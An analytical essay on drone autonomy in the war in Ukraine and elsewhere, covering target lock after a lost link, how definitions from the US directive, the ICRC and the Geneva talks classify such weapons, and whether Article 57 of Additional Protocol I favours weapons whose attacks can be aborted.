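The Institute for the Study of War (2025) dates the growing Russian and Ukrainian interest in such machine vision to mid-2023 at the latest. Ukraine pursued it because drones kept losing their signal before they reached the target. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Mex, who hit a tank this way, says, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone's video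 feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which the drone locks on and continues after losing its signal.

While its link works, a drone with target lock is abort-capable, meaning it can receive and carry out an abort in flight. If the link fails, it becomes a fire-and-forget weapon and homes on the marked object as a Javelin would.

In one respect the drone's operator is worse placed than the Javelin gunner, who knows before firing that the missile cannot be recalled. The drone operator marks a vehicle without knowing whether the link will hold, and may accept a doubtful target because they expect a second look. But they may have watched the vehicle for several minutes, and the remaining flight is usually short.

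The time between lock-on and impact depends on how far away the drone locks on and how fast it flies. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the Hornet's cameras can acquire a target at an average of 300 to 500 metres. From 300 metres at 300 kilometres an hour, the drone reaches its target in 3.6 seconds, too soon for the operator to abort even over a perfect link. From 500 metres at 200 kilometres an hour, it takes nine seconds. A working link would then leave almost four seconds in which an abort could still succeed, and losing the link would remove that chance.

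Better seekers lock on from farther away, which lengthens the time a weapon may fly on with nobody able to stop it, especially if it is a slower drone. The TFL-1, a guidance module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells for several types of drone, locks on from 400 metres, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. TASS, the Russian state news agency, cites a source who says that early versions of a system on Russia's Boomerang drones locked on within 200 metres and newer ones from up to a kilometre. At 25 metres a second, a drone covers 200 metres in eight seconds and a kilometre in 40. In 40 seconds, a person can walk about 55 metres, enough to come out of a house and reach a parked vehicle.

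The TASS source also says that the Boomerang's system follows visual contrast, such as the silhouette of a vehicle or building. Software of this kind cannot identify the people in or beside the vehicle. Smoke or a similar vehicle crossing the picture could shift the lock to the wrong object. The source credits the system with helping Russia take the town of Chasiv Yar, but this claim deserves caution because it comes from an unnamed source in state media.

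Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to a defence source cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, which also describes an optical system for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, drawing on the German newspaper BILD, describes more limited autonomy, in which software highlights objects and an operator approves a target before the drone strikes. Zhluktenko likewise says that people still control the systems now in the field to a considerable extent. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, the precise role of AI in the Hornet is very difficult to know. The accounts are compatible if software proposes and follows targets while a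 person approves them. They do not establish what a Hornet does if the link fails before anyone has approved a target, or therefore whether it can also search alone.

An operator may lose the ability to intervene even while the link works. The Ukrainian defence ministry, quoted by UNIAN, says that in the final phase of flight the operator of F-Drones' LITAVR drone controls only its speed, and the drone does everything else automatically. From that description, it isn't obvious how the operator could abort the attack during that phase.

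### The Spider's Web operation

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched them close to air bases. It says the operation, called Spider's Web, hit 41 Russian aircraft. Ukraine also says that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets.

This goes further than target lock, because no operator had to mark a particular aircraft in live video. According to Ukraine, planners chose the bases and routes, and software recognised the aircraft at the end. The closest older system is probably the SLAM-ER missile, which uses stored reference images. The risk to civilians seems to have been fairly low, since the targets were large aircraft parked on military bases. The same function would be far more dangerous on a street where army trucks and delivery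 vans look alike.

But the evidence is thin. UNIAN's report of Ukraine's claim doesn't include how many drones lost their signal or how many of those then hit their targets. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports the claim alongside an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

### A drone that selected its own target in Sweden

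A demonstration in January 2026 is a better example of a weapon that searches alone. At its Winter Demo in Karlskoga, the Swedish arms maker BAE Systems Bofors showed a drone from its Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, with software from the Uppsala company Scaleout Systems. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says that an onboard model distinguished several types of target during the search and that onboard logic selected among them according to the mission's priorities. It also says that the drone did not depend on a continuous radio link to adjust its flight path.

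People set the limits of the mission, and one of them pressed a button to start it. The drone located several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which draws on Scaleout's video. A pilot stood by as a failsafe and could take control. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the pilot did not need to and that the connection stayed up throughout.

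The drone selected and attacked a target without help, but its link to the pilot was intact. If the search took 200 seconds, the rest of the mission lasted up to two minutes, ample time for an alert pilot to stop an attack. Jamming would have prevented the pilot from doing so, and Scaleout's description implies that the drone would then have carried on. TechRadar also notes that BAE Systems Bofors' own release does not mention the strike. It presents the event as a three-day gathering of about 20 startups and technology companies.

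Scaleout's technical post *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such software works. It describes an Arctic strike demonstration at Karlskoga with a different airframe, the Airolit S1, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. An onboard computer looks for known vehicle types in each camera frame, with a delay of about 30 milliseconds. It estimates a vehicle's distance by comparing its apparent size with the stored real size of its type. Averaging many frames brought the estimated position to within one or two metres of the true one. The software then scores every detected vehicle and steers towards the highest-scoring one. If that vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and resumes the pursuit when a new detection passes a confidence threshold.

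Two of these steps could change the target without anyone's knowledge. The scores update continuously, so a higher-ranked vehicle that comes into view may replace the one the drone was pursuing. A drone that has lost sight of its target might also pick up another vehicle of the same type when it arrives. The post lists three target types, all military (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), and describes no check for people nearby.

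Another weakness is that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city, as Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. He proposes retraining models on data from the front and releasing several new versions, perhaps within a single day. That should help with recognition, but a crew that receives a new version every few hours has little chance to learn how it fails. Tom's Hardware reports no procurement order and no use in combat so far.

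### Ways to keep the link

Armies can also try to avoid losing the link. A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a thin cable that it unwinds as it flies. There is no radio signal to jam, and the drone can fly behind a building or close to the ground without losing the picture. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Ukrainian brigades adopted such drones after Russian forces introduced them in the Kursk region. The operator keeps the whole abort window as long as the cable stays intact.

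The cable can snag or become visible, which may expose the drone, and it makes setting up harder, according to DW. Its length also limits the drone's range, and a longer spool leaves less lifting capacity for the battery and warhead. This rules out fibre for weapons like the Hornet, which attacks targets 150 kilometres away or more.

Waiting uses up cable as well. A drone circling at 25 metres a second unwinds 1.5 kilometres of cable a minute, or 15 kilometres in ten minutes. Quadcopters can avoid this by hovering or landing, but a fixed-wing munition has to keep moving, so using a cable to make its abort dependable would remove much of its ability to loiter. The weapon also still needs a lost-link behaviour in case the cable snaps.

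Over longer distances, Russia has turned to mesh networks, in which drones pass the control signal from one to the next. When it first put communications on long-range drones, in early 2025, the connections were unreliable and Ukraine could jam them. Serious testing of Starlink and mesh systems followed later that year, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026). *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how, by October 2026, Russian long-range attack drones were sending back live pictures of Kyiv. These links let a person steer and, in principle, call off a drone that could previously only fly to coordinates. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Russia used such links to attack a passenger train in Zhytomyr.

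Ukrainian crews report good results with satellites. A member of one crew says in the Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* that the unit's new drones "don't lose signal", which is hard to reconcile with Zelenskyy's complaint a few weeks later. Associated Press' *Ukrainian midrange drones reshape the battlefield by targeting Russian supply lines* (2026) describes pilots in an office in the Kharkiv region who watch roads through thermal cameras and start the dive themselves when a vehicle appears. Their unit launched 800 midrange drones in May 2026 and hit intended targets with 650, or 81 per cent. The links evidently hold well enough for most attacks to succeed. But the hit rate doesn't show whether they held until impact, because target lock may have completed some dives.

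### Does jamming make autonomy necessary?

The first argument for autonomy is that jamming has brought down drones. If weapons abandon an attack whenever they lose the signal, the enemy can protect a tank with a jamming transmitter. The War Zone adds that an operator's transmissions can reveal both the drone and the operator, while a drone that selects its own targets can operate without transmitting. It also argues that autonomous drones cost less than drones with long-distance links, so a country that insists on human control could be heavily outnumbered.

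Critics can reply that people decide, when they program a weapon, what it will do if jamming cuts its link. The Blaze shows that a manufacturer can combine advanced homing software with a rule to give up. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes a drone team that paused at the limit of its delegated authority, and presents the pause as a success. The essay is evidence that such restraint is possible, but weaker evidence that BAE's weapons will have it, because the company's Swedish subsidiary staged the ALMA demonstration.

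The experience in Ukraine is a much stronger argument for target lock than for weapons that search alone. Zhluktenko complains about signals that fail after a person has selected the target, and software that finishes the dive solves that problem. A weapon needs to search by itself only if it has no usable link for most of its flight, and relays and satellites have made that less common. US policy makes a similar distinction by forbidding semi-autonomous weapons to select new targets after communications fail.

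Breaking off an attack could save a family in a town, but it mainly saves the enemy's tank on a stretch of front that civilians left long ago. Crews could in principle choose for each mission what the weapon does when it loses the link. Scaleout says its software allows different levels of autonomy depending on the mission, the aircraft and the rules of engagement.

Designers could also limit how long a drone can pursue a locked target after losing its link. With a five-second limit, a Hornet diving at top speed could still finish an attack from 400 metres, which takes 4.8 seconds, but a slower drone that locked on from a kilometre away could no longer fly for 40 seconds without supervision. However, the limit would be a software setting. A commander who is losing drones to jamming would have good reason to raise it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

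Armies want autonomy to make up for a shortage of people as well as to withstand jamming, and a weapon that breaks off its attack when it loses the link does not ease that shortage. Agris Kipurs, who runs Origin Robotics, told Business Insider that small countries such as Latvia need autonomy because they lack infantry. Ukraine hopes that one person will be able to control many systems at once. In June 2026 its defence ministry announced that a company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor's attack sequence, leaving the operator to choose the target and give the order to strike. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics expects robots to carry out practically autonomous operations in combat within 12 months. This demand for autonomy would remain even if nobody could jam the datalink.

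## Does an abort function change whether a weapon counts as autonomous?

Under the main definitions in use, an abort function does not change whether a weapon counts as autonomous. The Ukrainian interceptor that automates 95 per cent of its attack would not be an autonomous weapon under US policy, because its operator still chooses the target. A munition that finds its own targets would be one, even if a supervisor with a flawless datalink watched it throughout and could abort the attack until the last few seconds.

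### Definitions from Washington, the Red Cross and Geneva

The American definitions appear in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest public version (2023) calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

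This wording may change. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the order. The deadline passed in September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses almost the same test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore can't know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The ICRC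 excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in "locking on" to targets that people have already defined. It includes certain loitering munitions and landmines, although the US directive leaves landmines out.

States negotiating in Geneva agreed by consensus in September 2026 on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. They worked through a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes and analyses the description. The description covers combinations of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In November the treaty's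 members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Only the Geneva definition is limited to lethal attacks. The US directive also covers non-lethal force, although the United States, China, Israel, Russia and Ukraine were among the states that wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the Geneva text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Several delegations stressed that a weapon may meet the Geneva definition without being illegal, since a separate part of the text covers prohibitions.

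None of these definitions exempts weapons that a supervisor can stop, and the US directive is explicit about this. The ICRC observes that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene, so it plainly thinks a supervised weapon can still be autonomous. The Geneva wording is less clear, but on an ordinary reading, a supervisor who could have stopped an attack and didn't has not intervened in it.

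### Why a fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous

The directive gives "fire and forget" munitions as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. It governs only American forces, but anyone can apply its definitions to other countries' weapons. This section applies them, along with the ICRC's, to four weapons from earlier sections.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target? | Can an operator abort? | US category | ICRC category |
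| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Javelin | The gunner | No | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Harop | The operator, from video | Yes | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Harpy, in its fire-and-forget form | The weapon | No | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Mini Harpy, in its fully autonomous mode with a supervisor | The weapon | Yes | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |

One of the two semi-autonomous weapons has an abort function, and so does one of the two autonomous ones. You therefore can't tell which category a weapon belongs to from whether an operator can call it off.

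The United States defends this approach in a submission to the United Nations. It argues that the most important issue is whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets. It opposes definitions based on "levels" of autonomy or on technical criteria, which new technology could make obsolete.

The ICRC's reasoning gives another good reason to put the Javelin in a different category from autonomous weapons. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make, which is much harder than judging one attack on one vehicle, as a Javelin gunner does.

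But the categories don't reflect whether anyone can respond to a change after launch, which is the purpose of an abort. The Javelin gunner can't, while the Mini Harpy's supervisor may be able to. Sorting weapons by the length of the abort window would capture this difference, but it would also put bullets and artillery shells in the same class as the Harpy, because nobody can recall any of them. That class would be too broad to help identify machines that choose targets.

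The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles, so an FPV drone that its pilot steers all the way to impact seems to fall outside it. If the manufacturer adds target lock, the same drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon.

### What counts as selecting a target

The answer depends on the word "select", which has no agreed meaning. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows that in NATO doctrine selection is a long process of elimination. Political leaders approve kinds of targets, analysts propose candidates, staff check the intelligence and the law, commanders set priorities, and a crew confirms the target's identity just before the attack. No weapon in service does all of that. People decide which types of radar the Harpy may attack, and the weapon does only the last part, finding a particular radar of those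 types.

A government could use this to argue that hardly any weapon selects its own targets. In 2018 Britain told the Geneva group that systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, can detect a target using parameters set by a controller but cannot both detect and select one through their own reasoning. But during an engagement Phalanx searches, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input. On a literal reading of the US directive, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

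Diplomats in Geneva have tried to close this gap in successive drafts. The November 2024 version covered weapons that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) considered similar to the American definition. The May 2025 version dropped "identify", and the December version restored it with "and" in place of "and/or". Requiring a weapon to do both by itself may create a loophole, because people do some of the identifying when they write the target profile. Sari reports that the June 2026 draft addressed this by allowing a weapon to count as autonomous even if people had defined its set of potential targets, but not if the people carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or group of targets". He thinks the definition should depend more on this division of labour between operator and machine than on the exact list of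 verbs.

### In, on and out of the loop

In public debate, people more often use labels that describe the human's role. A human *in* the loop has to act before the weapon attacks, for example by approving a target. A human *on* the loop watches and can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. If humans are *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised one.

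The labels don't specify when the person decides. A Javelin gunner, whose part ends before the missile leaves the tube, is "in the loop", and so is a Harop operator who orders the dive and keeps watching for a reason to abort.

"On the loop" can be just as misleading. Suppose a drone's software picks out a truck only 300 metres away and starts a dive at the Hornet's top speed. On the delays assumed earlier, the drone hits the truck before an abort can take effect. The supervisor is still on the loop according to the manual, even though they cannot stop the strike. The directive partly addresses this by requiring an operator-supervised weapon to let its operator end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not specify a number of seconds. A weapon that failed this test would lose only the "operator-supervised" label and would still be autonomous.

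The labels also leave out how much the operator knows about the target. One operator may have followed a vehicle for ten minutes and seen soldiers load it. Another may see a blurred shape that software has marked as a tank, next to a button to approve the attack. Both count as "in the loop", although the second is mostly trusting the software.

The labels also don't specify which decision they refer to. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg journalists reviewed for NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational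 decisions". These statements are compatible if the critical decision is the order to start a mission, but much harder to reconcile if it is the choice of each target.

Manufacturers' labels can understate the human role. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must decide whether to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop.

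### A missile that locks on after launch

The directive also classes missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the intended target in its "acquisition basket". This is the area in which the seeker can pick up a target when it switches on.

A missile might fly for ten minutes towards a ship moving at 30 kilometres an hour. By the time the seeker switches on, the ship could be anywhere within five kilometres of its original position, an area of almost 80 square kilometres. If no other vessel is in that area, the missile will find the ship that the crew chose. If three other ships are there and the seeker can't tell the four apart, the missile may hit any of them.

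So the category depends on how the crew fires the missile and what else is in the area, as well as on the missile itself. Sari similarly argues that a weapon that homes on one preselected target does not select anything, but gradually becomes an autonomous weapon if the crew widens the search area until the seeker may attack any member of a class. The directive gives no probability at which the label should change.

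The ICRC's exclusion for weapons that lock on to pre-defined targets leads to much the same result. In Geneva, some delegations feared that the draft definition would cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles that armies can already use lawfully. The June draft's exception for specific targets would have reassured them. The sentence the experts adopted in September has no such exception, so on the basis of that sentence alone, states could still dispute whether it covers a missile that has to search for its target at the end of its flight.

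### A target group defined only by type

Under the directive, a specific target group is a discrete set, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A general class or type of target does not qualify, which rules out orders such as "attack any tank of this model". A munition is therefore semi-autonomous if the crew sends it after a column that scouts have just reported, but autonomous if the crew sends it to attack any matching tank in the valley. The Harpy counts as autonomous for the same reason, even though people load its list of radars.

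But a group of targets can scatter before the weapons arrive. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be ten kilometres away, anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

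The answer should depend on whether the drones can recognise those particular tanks. If they have followed each one since the group broke up, they are still pursuing targets the brigade selected. If they can recognise only the model, they will attack any tank of that model, including one that was never in the formation, so the software is selecting the targets regardless of the brigade's orders.

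The Spider's Web attack on Russian air bases is another doubtful case. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while Ukraine says software recognised the aircraft at the end. If the bombers parked at one base count as a specific group, the drones were semi-autonomous, even if nobody marked each aircraft. If the software's instruction amounted to "any bomber of this type", they were autonomous. On a fenced airfield full of bombers, the strikes would have been nearly the same either way.

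### An operator who merely fails to object

A munition might choose a vehicle, show it to the operator and attack after ten seconds unless the operator presses "abort". Under the directive, it would be an autonomous weapon with a supervisor, even though its maker might say that a human controls every strike. Semi-autonomous weapons have to leave target selection to the operator, and this operator can only reject a target the software has already selected.

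If the abort button were replaced with one marked "approve", the munition would become semi-autonomous. The distinction can look like a technicality, because the operator would see the same picture for the same ten seconds. A supervisor who studies the picture carefully and lets the attack continue may well have used more judgement than an operator who taps "approve" on every suggestion.

Still, it matters what happens if the operator does nothing, as in the simulation where missions needed a supervisor's approval. A munition that attacks unless the operator objects will attack even if the operator is silent only because jamming has cut off their view.

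### A weapon that switches modes in flight

For approval purposes, the Pentagon treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, even if an operator would normally choose its targets. The rule is sensible because switching modes may only require changing a software setting.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on whether the definition considers how it is intended to operate or what it is capable of doing. Just Security reports that the Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that its design and operating procedures require an operator's consent before it attacks. It can therefore pass as semi-autonomous under the US definition. The Geneva text covers any system "capable" of selecting and engaging targets without intervention, which, read literally, could include the Altius.

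A test based on capability is harder to evade, because a government can't escape it by promising to leave a function switched off. But it could cover weapons that crews never use without approval, and EJIL: Talk! warns that it might extend to sensors and computers in a network merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. A test based on intended use avoids these problems, but outsiders can't inspect intentions, and a commander may change them under pressure.

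Losing the communications link can switch a drone from semi-autonomous to autonomous operation without anyone changing a setting. If the drone has already locked on to a target that a person chose, it remains semi-autonomous as it continues towards that target. But if it is designed to search for a new target when the link fails, it enters an autonomous mode. The crew of such a drone would not know at launch whether they or the software would select the target, because that would depend on whether enemy jamming cut the link.

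### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a UN Panel of Experts on Libya described its use against retreating forces there a year earlier and credited it with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. According to Just Security, the panel described logistics convoys and retreating fighters being identified and attacked without a data connection between operator and munition, which led some analysts to conclude that the weapon had been fully autonomous.

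The important difference is whether a person or the weapon finds the target. A fire-and-forget missile goes after something that a person has already found. If the Kargu-2 searched for trucks or fighters itself and attacked those that matched a profile, it was autonomous under the American and ICRC definitions.

But the panel's phrase describes what the weapon could do, not who or what selected the target in any particular strike. The missing data connection doesn't settle this either, because an operator might have marked a truck on the screen before the link failed, and the munition would then have been doing the same job as a Javelin. Sari adds that, even taken at face value, the panel's account does not show that the munition developed, checked and validated its targets on board. That is true, but finding and attacking one matching truck would be enough to make a weapon autonomous under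 the US directive.

STM disputes that the Kargu-2 is fully autonomous and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes from start to finish. This statement is evidence of how the company intends customers to use the munition, but it doesn't establish what the forces in Libya did, and STM has a commercial interest in the answer. To settle the matter, investigators would need the video, the mission settings or a crew member's account for a specific strike.

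The V2U, a loitering munition Russia deployed in February 2025, raises the same difficulty. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. Finding its cameras and computer in wreckage would not by itself show whether a person had picked the target before launch.

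## Does the law of war require weapons that can be aborted?

No rule in the law of war requires every weapon to have an abort function. Artillery shells, bullets and most missiles lack one, and armies may use them lawfully. But when a commander has both kinds of weapon available, the law can require the commander to use the one that an operator can call off. Whether it does depends on the place, the target and the time available, and hardly at all on whether the weapon counts as autonomous.

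Three principles govern attacks. Distinction requires armed forces to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take practical steps to spare civilians, even when the attack would satisfy the other two principles.

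### Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the 1949 Geneva Conventions sets out the precautions, opening with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. The ICRC lawyer Jean-François Quéguiner points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that "military operations" is a wider term than "attacks" and includes movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. On that reading, the duty already applies while a loitering munition is flying out and searching.

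The next duties apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate.

The article also covers attacks already under way, which "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A plain-language list from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) states this duty as "Abort the mission".

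The earlier duties are addressed only to planners and decision-makers. The duty to cancel applies to them too, but primarily to those who carry out the attack, according to the ICRC's official commentary on the Protocol, as Quéguiner reports it. The commentary dates from 1987, before IAI unveiled the Harpy. The ICRC has finished updating its commentaries on the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and is turning to the Protocols next, so lawyers still have to apply the existing commentary to weapons that appeared after it was written.

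### Who has to follow these rules

The Protocol applies in wars between states and binds the states that have ratified it. Russia and Ukraine have ratified it, but the United States and Israel, which make many of the weapons described here, have not.

Customary law fills much of that gap. It binds all states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law, and it also binds armed groups. In the ICRC's study of custom, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, conclude that constant care and all feasible precautions are customary duties in both wars between states and civil wars. They add that no state has made a reservation to the constant-care paragraph of Article 57. The study is evidence of custom, not law itself, but the United States has long taken a similar position on the duty to cancel. A US Air Force pamphlet copied the wording of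 that duty in 1976, while states were still negotiating the Protocol.

Article 57 of the Protocol states flatly that an attack shall be cancelled, whereas the customary rule, Rule 19 of the study, requires each party to do "everything feasible" to cancel it. Britain similarly limited its treaty obligation when it ratified the Protocol, declaring that the duty applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack.

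### The argument for preferring an abort-capable weapon

The case for a legal preference can be set out in five steps:

1. An attacker must take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapon to minimise harm to civilians.
2. Between launch and impact, a civilian may appear, or the target may turn out to be something else.
3. With an abort-capable weapon, an operator can sometimes respond to such a change. With a fire-and-forget missile, nobody can.
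4. Where such changes are likely, and the weapons are otherwise similar, the abort-capable one should therefore cause less civilian harm.
5. So if a commander has such a weapon and can practicably use it there, the commander must choose it.

The first step is the law as written, and the second and third are facts about the weapons. The fourth is a prediction that could be wrong if links drop out or operators don't notice people in time.

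Lawyers disagree mainly about the fifth. Quéguiner concludes that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons, even if they can afford them, but must use them if they have them and can practically do so. He is writing about precision, but his reasoning also applies to the ability to abort an attack, because Article 57 refers to minimising harm and doesn't specify how a weapon should achieve it.

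He concedes that most legal writers take the opposite view. One of them, Danielle Infeld, argued in 1992 that the law defines legitimate targets but does not regulate which weapon an attacker uses against them, provided that the attack is proportionate. Australia's 1994 military manual likewise left the choice to the commander and stated that a force with guided weapons does not have to use them.

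The text of Article 57 favours Quéguiner's view. Its drafters evidently wanted more than a proportionality test, because they included a separate duty to minimise harm in the choice of weapons. If proportionality were the only test, that duty would be redundant, and a commander could choose the more dangerous of two weapons for no reason, as long as the expected deaths were not excessive.

The argument for requiring weapons that can be aborted is easier to defend if it relies only on the rules for choosing weapons, and not also on the duty to cancel an unlawful attack. If that duty required soldiers to use weapons they can stop, it would also outlaw rifles, because a bullet cannot be stopped once fired.

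### Three objections

Britain's declaration supports the first objection, that nobody can breach a duty to cancel an attack when cancelling is impossible. Some versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile can take about 100 minutes to reach a target, and a crew with no means of diverting one after launch couldn't comply, whatever they learned during the flight. The objection is right about the crew after launch, but the duty to minimise harm applied to the earlier choice of missile, when other weapons may have been available.

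A lawful type of weapon can still be the wrong choice for a particular attack. This answers a second objection, that choosing a shell or a fire-and-forget missile cannot be a breach because armies may lawfully use both. Britain's manual on the law of armed conflict says that guided bombs have not made unguided ones unlawful, but that new technology does change the standard for choosing between them. Firing a shell at a trench in an empty field would not be a breach on this ground. Many shells and missiles also land within seconds, which leaves little time for anything to change.

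The hardest objection to answer concerns feasibility. Many states define "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists factors that may affect feasibility, including the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy and blast radius of available weapons, and the safety of the attacker's troops. It also allows an army to hold back certain weapons for later targets that are more important or more dangerous to civilians.

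This gives commanders considerable discretion, though not on every point. Scarcity is a sound reason to save a munition. Price is a weaker one once the army has bought the weapon, because using it up then matters mainly if the army can't replace it. The ICRC's list compares the extra protection for soldiers with the extra danger to civilians, so a small gain in soldiers' safety would not justify unlimited harm to civilians. The comparison often favours the loitering munition anyway, because its operator can stay behind a hill, while a Javelin gunner has to see the target.

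A duty of this kind also holds rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones, which worries some lawyers. Quéguiner replies that "feasible" has always been a relative standard, and that the rules exist to protect civilians, who gain nothing if a well-equipped army fights as though it had no better weapons.

### A truck on a street

Suppose a company commander wants to destroy an army truck that soldiers are loading on a town street two kilometres away. One team has a Javelin and a clear view of the truck, and another has a Switchblade 300. Assume that either weapon would destroy the truck and endanger the same stretch of pavement. Both teams can watch the street and wait for it to empty before firing, so the weapons differ only in how late someone can stop the strike.

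This example also assumes that the missile takes 12 seconds to arrive. The gunner needs the same 2.5 seconds as any operator to notice a passer-by and hold fire, so anyone who appears less than 14.5 seconds before impact is too late to be spared. For the Switchblade, the delays assumed earlier total 5.1 seconds. If jamming cuts its link ten seconds before impact and the munition continues to the marked truck, the abort command has to arrive before the link fails, which raises the figure to 13.1 seconds.

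If people come along at random, the chance that at least one of them appears too late is

*chance = 1 − e^(−t/T)*

where t is the time in the second column below and T is the average gap between arrivals.

| Weapon | Too late to stop the strike | Busy street, one arrival every two minutes | Quiet street, one arrival an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Javelin | 14.5 s before impact | 11% | 0.4% |
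| Switchblade, link holds | 5.1 s | 4% | 0.1% |
| Switchblade, link fails and it continues | 13.1 s | 10% | 0.4% |

On the busy street, the Javelin would endanger a passer-by in about seven more of every hundred attacks. A commander who knew how busy the street was and had both weapons ready would need a good reason to fire the missile. The attack might well be proportionate if the truck was important enough, but it would be hard to say it minimised harm. On the quiet street, the difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, so almost any military reason could outweigh it.

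Urgency could justify using the missile instead of the Switchblade, which takes up to two minutes to deploy and another 72 seconds to fly two kilometres at cruising speed. If the truck is about to drive off with ammunition for a battery that is shelling the commander's troops, only the missile is fast enough. Urgency doesn't justify that choice if the soldiers will be loading the truck for another half hour.

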